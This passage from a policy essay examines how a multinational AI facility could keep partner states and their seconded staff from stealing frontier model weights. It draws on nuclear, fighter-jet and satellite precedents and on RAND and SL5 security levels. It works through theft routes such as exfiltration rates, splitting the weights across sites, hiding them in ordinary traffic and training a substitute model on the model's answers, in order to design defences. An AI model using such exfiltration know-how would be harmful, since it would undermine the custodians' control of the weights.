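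The smuggling case is a problem for this plan too. At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million buys more than 5,000 chips. A large model may need only a few dozen to run, so one smuggling network could have supplied enough for about a hundred copies. Inspectors looking for secret training runs can concentrate on clusters of thousands of chips, but they would have to track much smaller clusters to control the use of published weights.

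Older chips without the new controls would also remain in use for years, a difficulty Gomes acknowledges. People can run compressed versions of smaller models on consumer computers. A state that owns its chips can take them apart in a laboratory, as the host of a joint facility could. Hardware controls might work reasonably well against a company that wants to stay within the law, but they would do much less to stop a government or a well-equipped criminal group.

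A project that relies on the controls would have to install them before publishing the weights, because otherwise people would already be running the weights on uncontrolled machines. The controls would also make licensed copies safer, so they would not be a reason to choose open release in particular.

### Waiting before release

The partners could instead keep the weights closed at first and publish them once stronger models exist, much as Sastry and colleagues suggested. Until then, the facility would still need central, split or licensed custody, but the partners would know when that arrangement was due to end.

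Publishing the weights after a delay would reduce the value of stealing them without eliminating it. With a one-year delay, a partner that copied the model on the first day would gain a lead of at most a year, and one that copied it after nine months would gain at most three months. If downloadable models were already nearly as good, even a first-day copy would be worth less. The facility would have to guard its newest model closely but could spend less on guarding older ones.

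"Once stronger models exist" could mean that they exist only inside the joint facility or that outsiders can already download one. In the first case, publishing the old model still gives outsiders something new. In the second, publication adds little danger but also little benefit. If a treaty stops anyone outside the project from training models that large, no stronger public model will appear. The partners would then have to release the old model because their own new one was better, which doesn't make the old one any safer.

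Some dangers shrink with time. If trusted organisations use a model to find and repair flaws in their software before its weights are released, attackers will find fewer flaws when they get the model a year later. Anthropic used this approach when it first gave selected organisations access to Mythos. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen this year could probably still do so next year, and reducing the harm would require better vaccines or detection.

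Releasing every model's weights on a fixed date would therefore be a poor rule. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes tiers of release, in which models shown to be safer are released more openly. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on the risk thresholds, and developers would offer frontier models only through restricted access. The partners in a joint facility would also have to agree on who runs the safety tests, because a host that wanted to keep its advantage could call a model unsafe for years, and a partner that wanted its own copy might accept weak evidence of safety.

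Partners could combine delayed release with split custody to protect themselves from a host that kept postponing the release. If the United States shut out its eight allies in Forethought's plan, six of them could decrypt the weights and publish them early, provided that they had kept copies of the encrypted file and that unlocking it did not require an American share. Publication would end the host's exclusive use of the model even if the host had already moved a copy beyond the reach of a kill switch. But the allies would also be giving the model to their own adversaries, and the host might reasonably doubt that they would publish it.

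## Leaks by staff and lockout by hosts in earlier shared programmes

Earlier programmes in which states shared secret and valuable technology offer some evidence about how often staff take it home and how often the host keeps it from its partners. The best-known leak came from Urenco, a company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded in 1971 to enrich uranium. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate uranium-235. The same kind of machine can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

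### How Khan reached the centrifuge designs

The three governments had signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. A joint committee of their representatives supervised the work, and nobody from a fourth country could see confidential information without the committee's express agreement. However, each government enforced the rules on its own territory. Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, explained this to the British Parliament while describing how badly the arrangement had failed (Hansard, 1979).

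Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. He first visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employer's consent, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). In late 1974 the Dutch partner asked him to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. A veteran of the programme said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* that the Dutch were "in a hurry" to set up the German machine.

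Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on the affair. Khan took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and someone saw him carrying a writing pad in the production area. He also asked staff to photograph drawings for him. The summary mentions a misunderstanding that gave him secret papers he was not cleared to see, but also describes him as cleared for them. Nobody consulted the joint committee in either case.

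In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975 as Dutch officials grew suspicious. He left for Pakistan that December with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

The Dutch authorities did not report the breach to their partners for years, although the treaty required them to. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, as allegations appeared in the press, and received one in October. Lamont said the Dutch had given no satisfactory explanation for their silence. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had called the debate, argued that an earlier warning might have made British officials ask why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Britain did not restrict exports of the inverters until November 1978.

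The Dutch were not much more open at home. Their published report said investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, though it was plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him (Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). The government kept from parliament a blunter finding that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO held (Kernenergie in Nederland, 2005).

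The joint committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle and that people had to apply them. A joint AI facility could easily repeat the mistake. If each partner vets its own staff and contractors, the other partners depend on its diligence, and a government that discovers a leak has a reason not to tell them, because the leak is embarrassing.

### What Pakistan still had to build

Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than two and a half years after he left the Netherlands. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s, about ten years after the theft. During that decade it had to build the plant, buy parts abroad, including 6,200 steel tubes in one order, and learn to run the machines. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the blueprints, since Pakistan had little industry that could make such parts.

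Khan later sold the technology to others, who often struggled with it. Iran received centrifuge drawings in about 1987, and until 1997 it was mainly trying to get a centrifuge to work. Many of its machines later became unbalanced and "turned to powder", in the words of the head of its atomic agency, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Technicians had assembled them without gloves, and the traces they left on the rotors were enough to upset the balance, a risk not mentioned in the blueprints. Libya bought 20 complete centrifuges and parts for many more, but inspectors who arrived in January 2004 found the equipment in unopened boxes.

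In August 1988 Bruno Stemmler, a former employee of MAN, a German contractor in the Urenco programme, flew to Baghdad with a stack of centrifuge documents 20 to 30 centimetres thick. ExportControls.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology* describes how he and a former colleague explained the drawings, advised on manufacturing and repaired a vacuum fault in a test machine. Iraqi engineers had already spent a year on a cruder American design, and said the new drawings "might have looked strange" without that experience. Even with this help, Iraq would probably have needed until the mid-1990s to make weapon-grade uranium in quantity if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990.

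A thief with enough chips could be running stolen model weights within days, whereas a thief with centrifuge blueprints still has to build the plant. The other partners would have had years to notice and restrict Pakistan's purchases, but partners in an AI facility would have very little time to respond to stolen weights.

Some researchers doubt that Khan's theft mattered as much as its fame suggests. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, citing the history of twenty national programmes. An early American study reached a similar view, but expected a less developed country to need outside help to do it quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. If so, Khan saved Pakistan time and gave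 it better machines, but Pakistan might eventually have built centrifuges without him. Few states, however, have the chips to train their own equivalent of a frontier model, so stealing weights could make a larger difference to what a poorer state can do, at least until the model becomes outdated.

### Centrifuges that their operators cannot inspect

Urenco's later arrangements leave most staff at its plants with much less to copy. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), designs and makes the centrifuges. Urenco and a French nuclear company each own half of it. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that plants in Europe and the United States operate as "black boxes". The operator runs the plant and sells the enriched uranium but has no access to the technology inside.

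The Treaty of Cardiff, which Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and France signed in 2005, protects both the secrecy of centrifuge technology and customers' supply of centrifuges. Its text, in the UK Government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), requires all four governments to agree before anyone transfers the technology outside their territory. Owning shares does not give shareholders access to classified information. A national agency that suspects a leak must promptly tell the others, investigate and report what it finds. Urenco and its French partner are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need, which makes it harder for one government to deprive another's plant of them.

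Despite the black-box arrangement, a few people at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary have received classified information about the centrifuges' design, partly because the regulator had to check that the plant was safe. A joint AI facility would face the same difficulty with safety testers, some of whom might need direct access to the weights.

*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges black boxes a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it. However, they make the user dependent on the supplier. The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States opened in New Mexico in 2010. World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note* notes that the plant's centrifuges come from the Netherlands. Centrus, an American company with its own centrifuge to sell, says the country urgently needs enrichment capacity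 it owns.

The closest equivalent to the New Mexico centrifuges would be model weights held on a protected machine in a partner's territory. If the United States forced open a centrifuge, its engineers would still have to learn how to make thousands of them, whereas breaking into a protected AI chip would give it a finished model. The United States has also had little reason to steal from friendly governments that were willing to supply it, so the good record in New Mexico is better evidence about contractors and staff than about a determined host.

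A partner might also use the technology for something the others had not expected. In June 2026 Britain asked Urenco to help it produce fuel for military reactors. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) explains that the Treaty of Almelo forbids the joint company to make weapon-grade uranium for bombs, but does not stop Britain, which already has nuclear weapons, from using the technology in a separate, non-commercial plant. The other partners could try to block the supply of centrifuges by a vote within ETC, but the Dutch government seems willing to help. Its foreign minister told parliament that Britain had reserved this right when Urenco began. The founders of an AI project would have to decide what each member may do with the model on its own, as well as what the joint organisation may do.

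### The Manhattan Project leaked, then shut Britain out

Britain's atomic research was ahead of America's in some respects in 1941, but by 1943 the United States was building plants that Britain could not afford in wartime. In August 1943, Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement to pool the work. Scientists working on the same research problems could exchange information fully, but sharing the design and operation of the large plants required separate arrangements. British scientists saw little of the American plutonium plants.

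Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, had been spying for the Soviet Union for two years when he arrived with the British mission in December 1943. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, he worked on the theory of implosion, which sets off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the weapon. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, and estimates often put the time he saved it at one to two years.

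The Americans had accepted British assurances about the mission's members, and British security officers had cleared Fuchs despite reports that he was a communist. Three decades later, the joint committee at Urenco also relied on national vetting. Fuchs needed the secrets for his job, so limits on what each worker could know hindered him less than Khan's formal clearance should have hindered Khan. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he began spying.

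By then the United States had ended atomic cooperation with Britain. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both governments decided to end it. But Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the sharing of atomic secrets with any other country. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the wartime promises, and American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park agreement, which someone had misfiled. Fuchs did not prompt the Act, since nobody had caught him yet, but another British scientist, Alan Nunn May, was arrested for passing secrets to the Soviet Union while Congress was considering the bill.

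The members of the mission went home with what they had learned. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. The lockout delayed Britain by several years and cost it a good deal of money, but the members' know-how allowed it to recover. A state shut out of a joint AI facility could recover in the same way only if it had enough chips.

The United States gradually reversed the policy. A 1954 law allowed controlled transfers of know-how for peaceful nuclear work, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. By passing it, the United States implicitly accepted that keeping the information from the Soviet Union no longer mattered, because the Soviets had developed everything themselves. A 1958 agreement restored military cooperation with Britain, which stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962 and has relied on American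 supplies since. The United States stopped making the material in 1992, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials links Britain's new enrichment plans to doubts about how long American supplies will last. A partner can therefore run short even if the host has kept its promises for decades.

For a joint AI project, the 1946 law is a more worrying precedent than an outright seizure, because nobody in Washington had to decide to cheat an ally. Congress passed a law that overrode a secret agreement it did not know about. Partners would be safer with a public treaty that Congress had approved, though a later Congress could still pass a conflicting law.

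### Partners in the F-35 without its source code

The United States developed the F-35 fighter aircraft with eight partner countries. Britain contributed about $2 billion, more than any other partner, and expected to be able to operate and upgrade its aircraft independently. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister responsible for buying defence equipment, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 without the technology needed for this. He signed up to the next phase that December after receiving assurances.

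The assurances did not include the full software. In 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers need to change a program. British and Australian staff instead work at a laboratory in Florida, preparing data files that help the aircraft recognise threats. This lets them adapt the aircraft to their own needs within limits, much as a partner might fine-tune a model through an interface.

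In July 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme after Turkey took delivery of Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. American officials feared that the S-400's radar would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made more than 900 of the parts. It had paid about $1.4 billion and formally accepted its first aircraft, but it did not have custody of them because they were still in the United States, where Turkish pilots were training.

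Turkey's role in the supply chain did not stop the United States from withholding the aircraft. The Pentagon expected replacing Turkish suppliers to cost between $500 million and $600 million, and it was prepared to pay. This counts against Belfield's idea that American allies could use their role in chip-making to restrain the host, though replacing ASML or TSMC would cost far more. Turkey had also acted first, and from the American point of view, the ability to withhold the aircraft was a safeguard that worked.

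A country that already has F-35s is harder to lock out than a user of a remote model. Its aircraft would become less useful without American spare parts and updates, but they could keep flying for a while.

The F-35 programme has also lost information, though not through disloyal partners as far as the public record shows. In 2017 Australian officials disclosed that a hacker had taken about 30 gigabytes of sensitive but unclassified data from a small contractor, including some on the F-35. Like the thefts from Urenco, this one happened at a contractor, and a joint facility would have many contractors.

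### Intelsat shared its knowledge and lost its monopoly slowly

Under the interim agreements of 1964, the satellite organisation Intelsat gave every member free access to all its inventions, technical data and information. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance*, access to the technology was one of the main reasons European governments joined. They had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised their technology was not good enough.

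Intelsat shared its knowledge and still had nearly the whole market for international satellite communications for more than a decade. Domestic systems began to compete with it in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. The shared knowledge may have helped some of these competitors, but it is hard to say how much, since European governments were also paying for their own satellite research.

Knowledge was also of limited use without rockets. The United States was the only member that could launch such satellites, and it agreed to launch the French and German satellite Symphonie only if the two countries did not use it commercially. This encouraged European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. American export rules also made it difficult for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes.

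If an AI project shared its training methods but kept the weights, access to chips could limit other members as access to rockets did, at least until they had enough chips of their own. It would limit a member less if that member had the weights.

Intelsat is also the best evidence that a dominant partner will give up power when it has promised to. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. The resulting 1973 agreement capped its votes at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition that lasted until 1979. The United States had expected its lead to shrink and cared most about the early decisions. It might be less willing to give up power if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

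### Programmes without a known leak

The cases of Khan, Fuchs and Turkey are famous because things went wrong, so studying only them would give a poor idea of how risky joint programmes are.

Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, ran a plant in southern France from 1979 to 2012. France supplied the technology and kept it secret, while partners including Italy, Spain and Belgium put in money and received enriched uranium. No partner is publicly known to have stolen the plant's design. Iran also bought a stake, through a joint company with France, and lent more than $1 billion for the plant. After the 1979 revolution, the two governments fell out over the money and the uranium. France eventually repaid the loan, but Iran never received any uranium, and Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

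Thirty-three years without a leak sounds reassuring, but a single record of that length cannot rule out a fairly high risk. If the chance of a leak were 3 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 33 years without one would be

0.97³³ ≈ 37 per cent

Even at almost 9 per cent a year, about one programme in twenty would manage it. Long records from several programmes would be more informative, especially if the programmes had similar security and equally determined enemies.

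Some shared programmes may also have had leaks that nobody discovered. In the 1990s, after the discoveries in Iraq, investigators examined security at Urenco and found no evidence that its own staff had passed technology to outsiders. But Arms Control Wonk's *When Did Pakistan Stop Theiving?* discusses unconfirmed signs that a later Pakistani centrifuge resembled one that Urenco developed between 1979 and 1983, after Khan had left. If Pakistan did copy it, someone other than Khan must have supplied the design.

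Most of these programmes were between allies, and the people who stole from them generally worked for outsiders, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a partner government ordered its own seconded staff to take the technology. The International Space Station is a better test of cooperation between rivals. Russia and the United States have kept it running together since 1998, through the wars in Ukraine, with no widely known case of either using it to steal the other's most sensitive technology. But each built its own modules, and their agreement requires them to share little technical data beyond what they need to connect and operate the modules safely. Partners in a joint AI facility would instead be working on the same set of weights.

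## Whether national staff could take the weights from an AI facility

A partner government might be able to get its own copy of the weights without a break-in, through its engineers who work at the joint facility. Whether they could take the weights would depend partly on the defences that AI companies already use against theft. But these companies don't usually employ people whom a foreign government has sent and can call home.

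### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal model weights or get closer to them, sorted into nine groups. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

| Group | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
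| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Misusing passwords and other credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving access |
| Undermining the access controls | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training a substitute on the model's answers |
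| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | An armed break-in or a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | A supplier that holds sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery or extortion |

The human intelligence group also includes getting a chosen candidate hired, putting pressure on the organisation, and using access that the organisation has approved. Secondment would give each partner state an advantage, since the state would choose the candidates and the facility would approve their access.

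RAND also divides attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5, according to the resources behind an operation. Each security level should stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
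| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; occasional integrity tests of staff; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

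A disgruntled employee belongs to the third class. A seconded engineer acting on orders would have the same access, plus help from an intelligence service that could supply unknown software flaws, advise on what to avoid and perhaps recruit a colleague. A joint facility that treated its seconded staff as ordinary employees would therefore build to SL3 when it needed SL4 or SL5.

The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels and on how serious the insider threat is, but they disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or unworkable.

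RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. A company in California would look to US agencies for that help. At a joint facility, the agency best placed to help would probably belong to the host state, and it would learn where the defences were weak.

### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out the measures that take years to prepare. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their document is a preliminary draft that they expect to change a good deal.

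Their network has no connection to the outside world. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the machines that need the weights for training, answering questions or research into how the model works. Staff elsewhere on the network can send requests to an enclave, but only tested and cryptographically signed programs can run there, so nobody can write code inside it and run it immediately. A researcher could therefore use the model every day without being able to open the file containing its weights, which is probably the most useful protection against insiders in the design.

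Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how much data can leave per second. Software limits are easier to defeat, because an administrator, or a thief with an administrator's password, might change them.

Thiergart and colleagues sort jobs into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and even then two of them must be present at all times. Two people, including at least one top-level custodian, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. To reach the top level, staff complete a long questionnaire modelled on the American government's security-clearance form, and investigators interview them and their references. The company screens them again every 13 months and restricts what they can do after they leave.

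The buildings meet American standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, staff enter through interlocking doors, and nobody may bring in a phone or other wireless device. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the racks holding the weights need metal shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power.

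The AI chips must keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, block access by the computer they are attached to, run only signed code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not meet all these requirements, because some of their protections depend on a separate processor and, like other trusted execution environments, they are vulnerable to physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that someone could combine several approved operations to leak data that no single operation would leak. They consider two possible defences promising, but current chips have no mechanism to prevent such leaks.

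Several of the problems they leave open matter particularly to a joint facility. They don't know whether a private organisation can vet staff well enough without government help, or how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. They also ask whether letting a site certify its own security provides much assurance. A company can choose its own security chief, but partners in a joint facility would have to agree on that person's nationality before they could rely on the certificate.

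The distance between sites is another problem. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Under Forethought's plan, half of the computing power would be outside the United States, so training one model across all the sites might be impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could work if couriers delivered updates once a day.

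### The level AI companies have reached

No leading company is close to SL5. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much further behind. The estimate was informal because companies don't publish their levels. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written about a year later, put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures from SL4. For example, Anthropic limits outgoing data through its network, although SL4 requires the limit to be in hardware.

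Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on its model weights, including a second employee's approval for access, a restriction to approved devices and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. The controls are meant to stop most attackers other than states, but not state programmes aimed specifically at the company or "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. By this definition, nearly every seconded engineer who helped to train a joint model would be a sophisticated insider.

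In August, Anthropic still believed that no frontier developer could defend against such insiders or the most advanced state attacks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's next report. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, says that Anthropic recommends a higher goal for the industry, which is to guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to SL4.

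Anthropic has made some progress towards isolated networks. In May 2026 it doubted that they would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had postponed the matching physical security measures to do other work, and it aims to complete most of a long list of general security improvements by July 2027.

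If partners opened a joint facility in 2026 with the defences of a leading AI company, a capable partner state that made a serious attempt could probably take the weights. The partners could achieve stronger security by designing a new site for SL5 from the start, since they would not have to rebuild a company that was already operating, but they would still need chips that nobody yet sells.

### Insider cases at AI companies

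The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing confidential information three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

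Ding took thousands of pages about the hardware, including chips, and the software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Model weights are not among the stolen material in these accounts. The documents could help a company build a training system but would not let it run Google's models.

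On 20 August the judge upheld the trade-secret convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding received a prison sentence of one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing against his conviction. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network.

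In April 2026 workers at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the key gave them about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, which was then available only to selected organisations. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The workers had used the model but had not reached its weights, so Anthropic had no stolen copy to recover.

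The weight leaks from Meta and Mistral described earlier also came from people outside the developer who had received the file legitimately. None of these cases involved an employee taking the weights of a closed frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the government security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

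### How long the weights would take to leave

A limit on outgoing data uses the size of the weights against the thief. The time needed to send them is

time = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

A one-terabyte file contains 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it takes 800 seconds at ten gigabits per second and 100 million seconds at ten kilobytes per second. For each speed limit, the table compares this time with the number of 1,000-token answers, at about four kilobytes each, that could leave the facility in a day.

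| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Answers that could leave per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 billion |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 22 million |
| 46 kilobytes per second | 250 days | 1 million |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 3.2 years | 216,000 |

Ten kilobytes per second would be enough for a few thousand officials and scientists who used the model for text, but not for a public service in nine countries. The limit must also leave room for logs, safety test results and any software the model writes. A one-minute video of 37.5 megabytes would occupy the whole connection for about an hour. Incoming data, such as new training material, need not count towards the limit.

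To use less of the allowance, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the partners remove the model's working notes from its answers before the answers leave the enclave, and do data-heavy research inside it. Compressing the text would also help, because ordinary text compresses far better than trained weights.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely restrict legitimate use. The table suggests that who is right depends on what the facility is for. A facility used mainly by its own researchers could manage with a strict limit. If the partners expected the facility to serve their whole economies, they would need a much looser limit and would have to rely more on noticing a theft in progress.

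The times in the table are for a thief who can use the whole connection. A thief who had to hide the weights among ordinary answers and could use only a tenth of the connection would need ten times as long, but quantising the weights from eight bits to four would halve the time. Having several sites would also help the thief. If nine enclaves each held the model and had a limit of ten kilobytes per second, a state with people at all nine could take a different ninth of the weights from each and finish in 129 days.

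To keep anyone from carrying the weights out on a drive, the facility would have to disable the ports on its machines, search people as they left and keep a record of every drive on site. The drives that couriers carried between enclaves would be particularly tempting to steal. The partners could encrypt them with a key that no courier held and send each one with couriers from two states.

A limit on outgoing data protects only the weights file. Someone could still memorize a training method and take it home, or use the model's answers to train another model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts roughly 10,000 conversations as enough for successful training of this kind if they produce a real improvement in the other model. At 10,000 tokens each, those conversations would total 400 megabytes and could leave in about 11 hours under the strictest limit in the table.

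### Staff who answer to another government

Security vetting normally looks for hidden loyalties. Investigators ask about debts, foreign relatives and contacts with foreign officials because any of these might lead an employee to work for another state. Thiergart and colleagues require staff at the middle sensitivity level and above to report foreign contacts, but seconded engineers openly work for another state, so they would have to report calls from their own employer.

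No single state could vet all the staff properly either. The best records on a Japanese engineer, for example, are in Japan, and the Japanese government might not want to share them with the host's security service. If Japan were planning a theft, it could also send a false file. An obvious compromise is for each state to vet its own staff, but the partners did this in the programmes that Khan and Fuchs stole secrets from.

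Secrecy programmes usually avoid the problem by admitting only cleared citizens. Anthropic does something similar with Claude Gov, its models for American national security work, whose users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on approved government networks. Even an American company would struggle to restrict all its research to cleared citizens. Thiergart said that a very high proportion of technical staff at these companies are not American citizens, that some may be impossible to replace, and that government clearance is too slow for the industry.

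If the host of a joint facility cleared only its own citizens to work near the weights, its partners would have nobody in a position to notice whether the host made a copy, and the cleared staff would be the people best placed to make one. RAND assumes for most of its analysis that a foreign state is trying to take the weights secretly. It warns that organisations have a significantly harder time protecting their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

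Punishment would deter seconded staff less than it deters company employees. Ding lived in the United States, where prosecutors could charge him. The founding treaty would determine whether the host country could prosecute a seconded engineer. Diplomats have immunity from criminal prosecution in the country where they serve, whereas staff of international organisations usually have it only for official acts. Stealing the weights is not an official act, but the organisation might have to waive immunity or settle whether it applied before a prosecution could go ahead. Meanwhile, the engineer's government could call the engineer home, and many states do not extradite their own citizens.

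The treaty could say that immunity does not cover theft. It could also punish any state whose staff took the weights, for example by suspending its access to the model. This penalty would rarely apply if the other partners first had to prove that the government ordered the theft. In Ding's case, American prosecutors had an 11-day trial and thousands of stolen pages, and they still could not prove the link to the Chinese government that an espionage conviction required. The partners might do better to make each state responsible for thefts by its staff whether or not it ordered them, although an honest government would then be punished for the actions of one dishonest employee.

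They could also let each state reject people the others nominate. States can already refuse particular inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a host that wanted less scrutiny could use this right to keep out the most capable nominees.

### Rival staff as guards

An advantage of mixed staff is that they can watch each other. A two-person rule fails if both people want to break it. At a national laboratory, one government can order both of them to break it. At a joint facility, the partners could require the two to come from different states, preferably states that distrust each other.

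Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in a given year that a partner government decides to steal the weights, and a 2 per cent chance that a particular colleague from a rival state would help. If both people on duty come from the first state and would obey orders, the two-person rule leaves the risk at 10 per cent. With one from each state, it falls to

0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per cent

These figures are illustrative, and they flatter the rule. An intelligence service can look for the colleague most likely to help. If there were 20 rival custodians and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of being willing, the chance that at least one would be is

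1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

This would raise the risk back to about 3 per cent. The service would still have to work out whom to approach, and anyone who refused would probably report the approach. That is a serious deterrent, because a failed approach would expose the government's plan as well as its agent.

Custodians from rival countries would also have good reason to report what they saw. The Dutch authorities kept quiet about Khan for years, partly because the breach happened on their watch. A Chinese custodian who saw an American colleague copying a checkpoint, or an American who saw a Chinese colleague doing so, would have no such reason for silence. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so the partners would need cameras and logs that they all trusted to settle disputes. The founding countries in Forethought's proposal are all friendly, so their custodians might be less suspicious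 of each other and more willing to overlook something odd.

Adding guards increases the number of people who can get near the weights. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people, allowing for weekends and leave. If each of nine founding states wanted someone in the enclave at all times, the facility would need about 45 custodians, well above what RAND's strictest experts would accept. With one person from each of two states on duty at a time, ten would be enough, but the other seven states would have to trust those two.

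Most seconded staff would not need to be custodians, because they could design experiments, run safety tests and write training code from outside the enclave. But the custodians would have to check that code before signing it, and someone watching a colleague work is unlikely to spot a few harmful lines in a large program. Each partner would want its own programmers to review the code and build the final program independently, so that the partners could compare the results.

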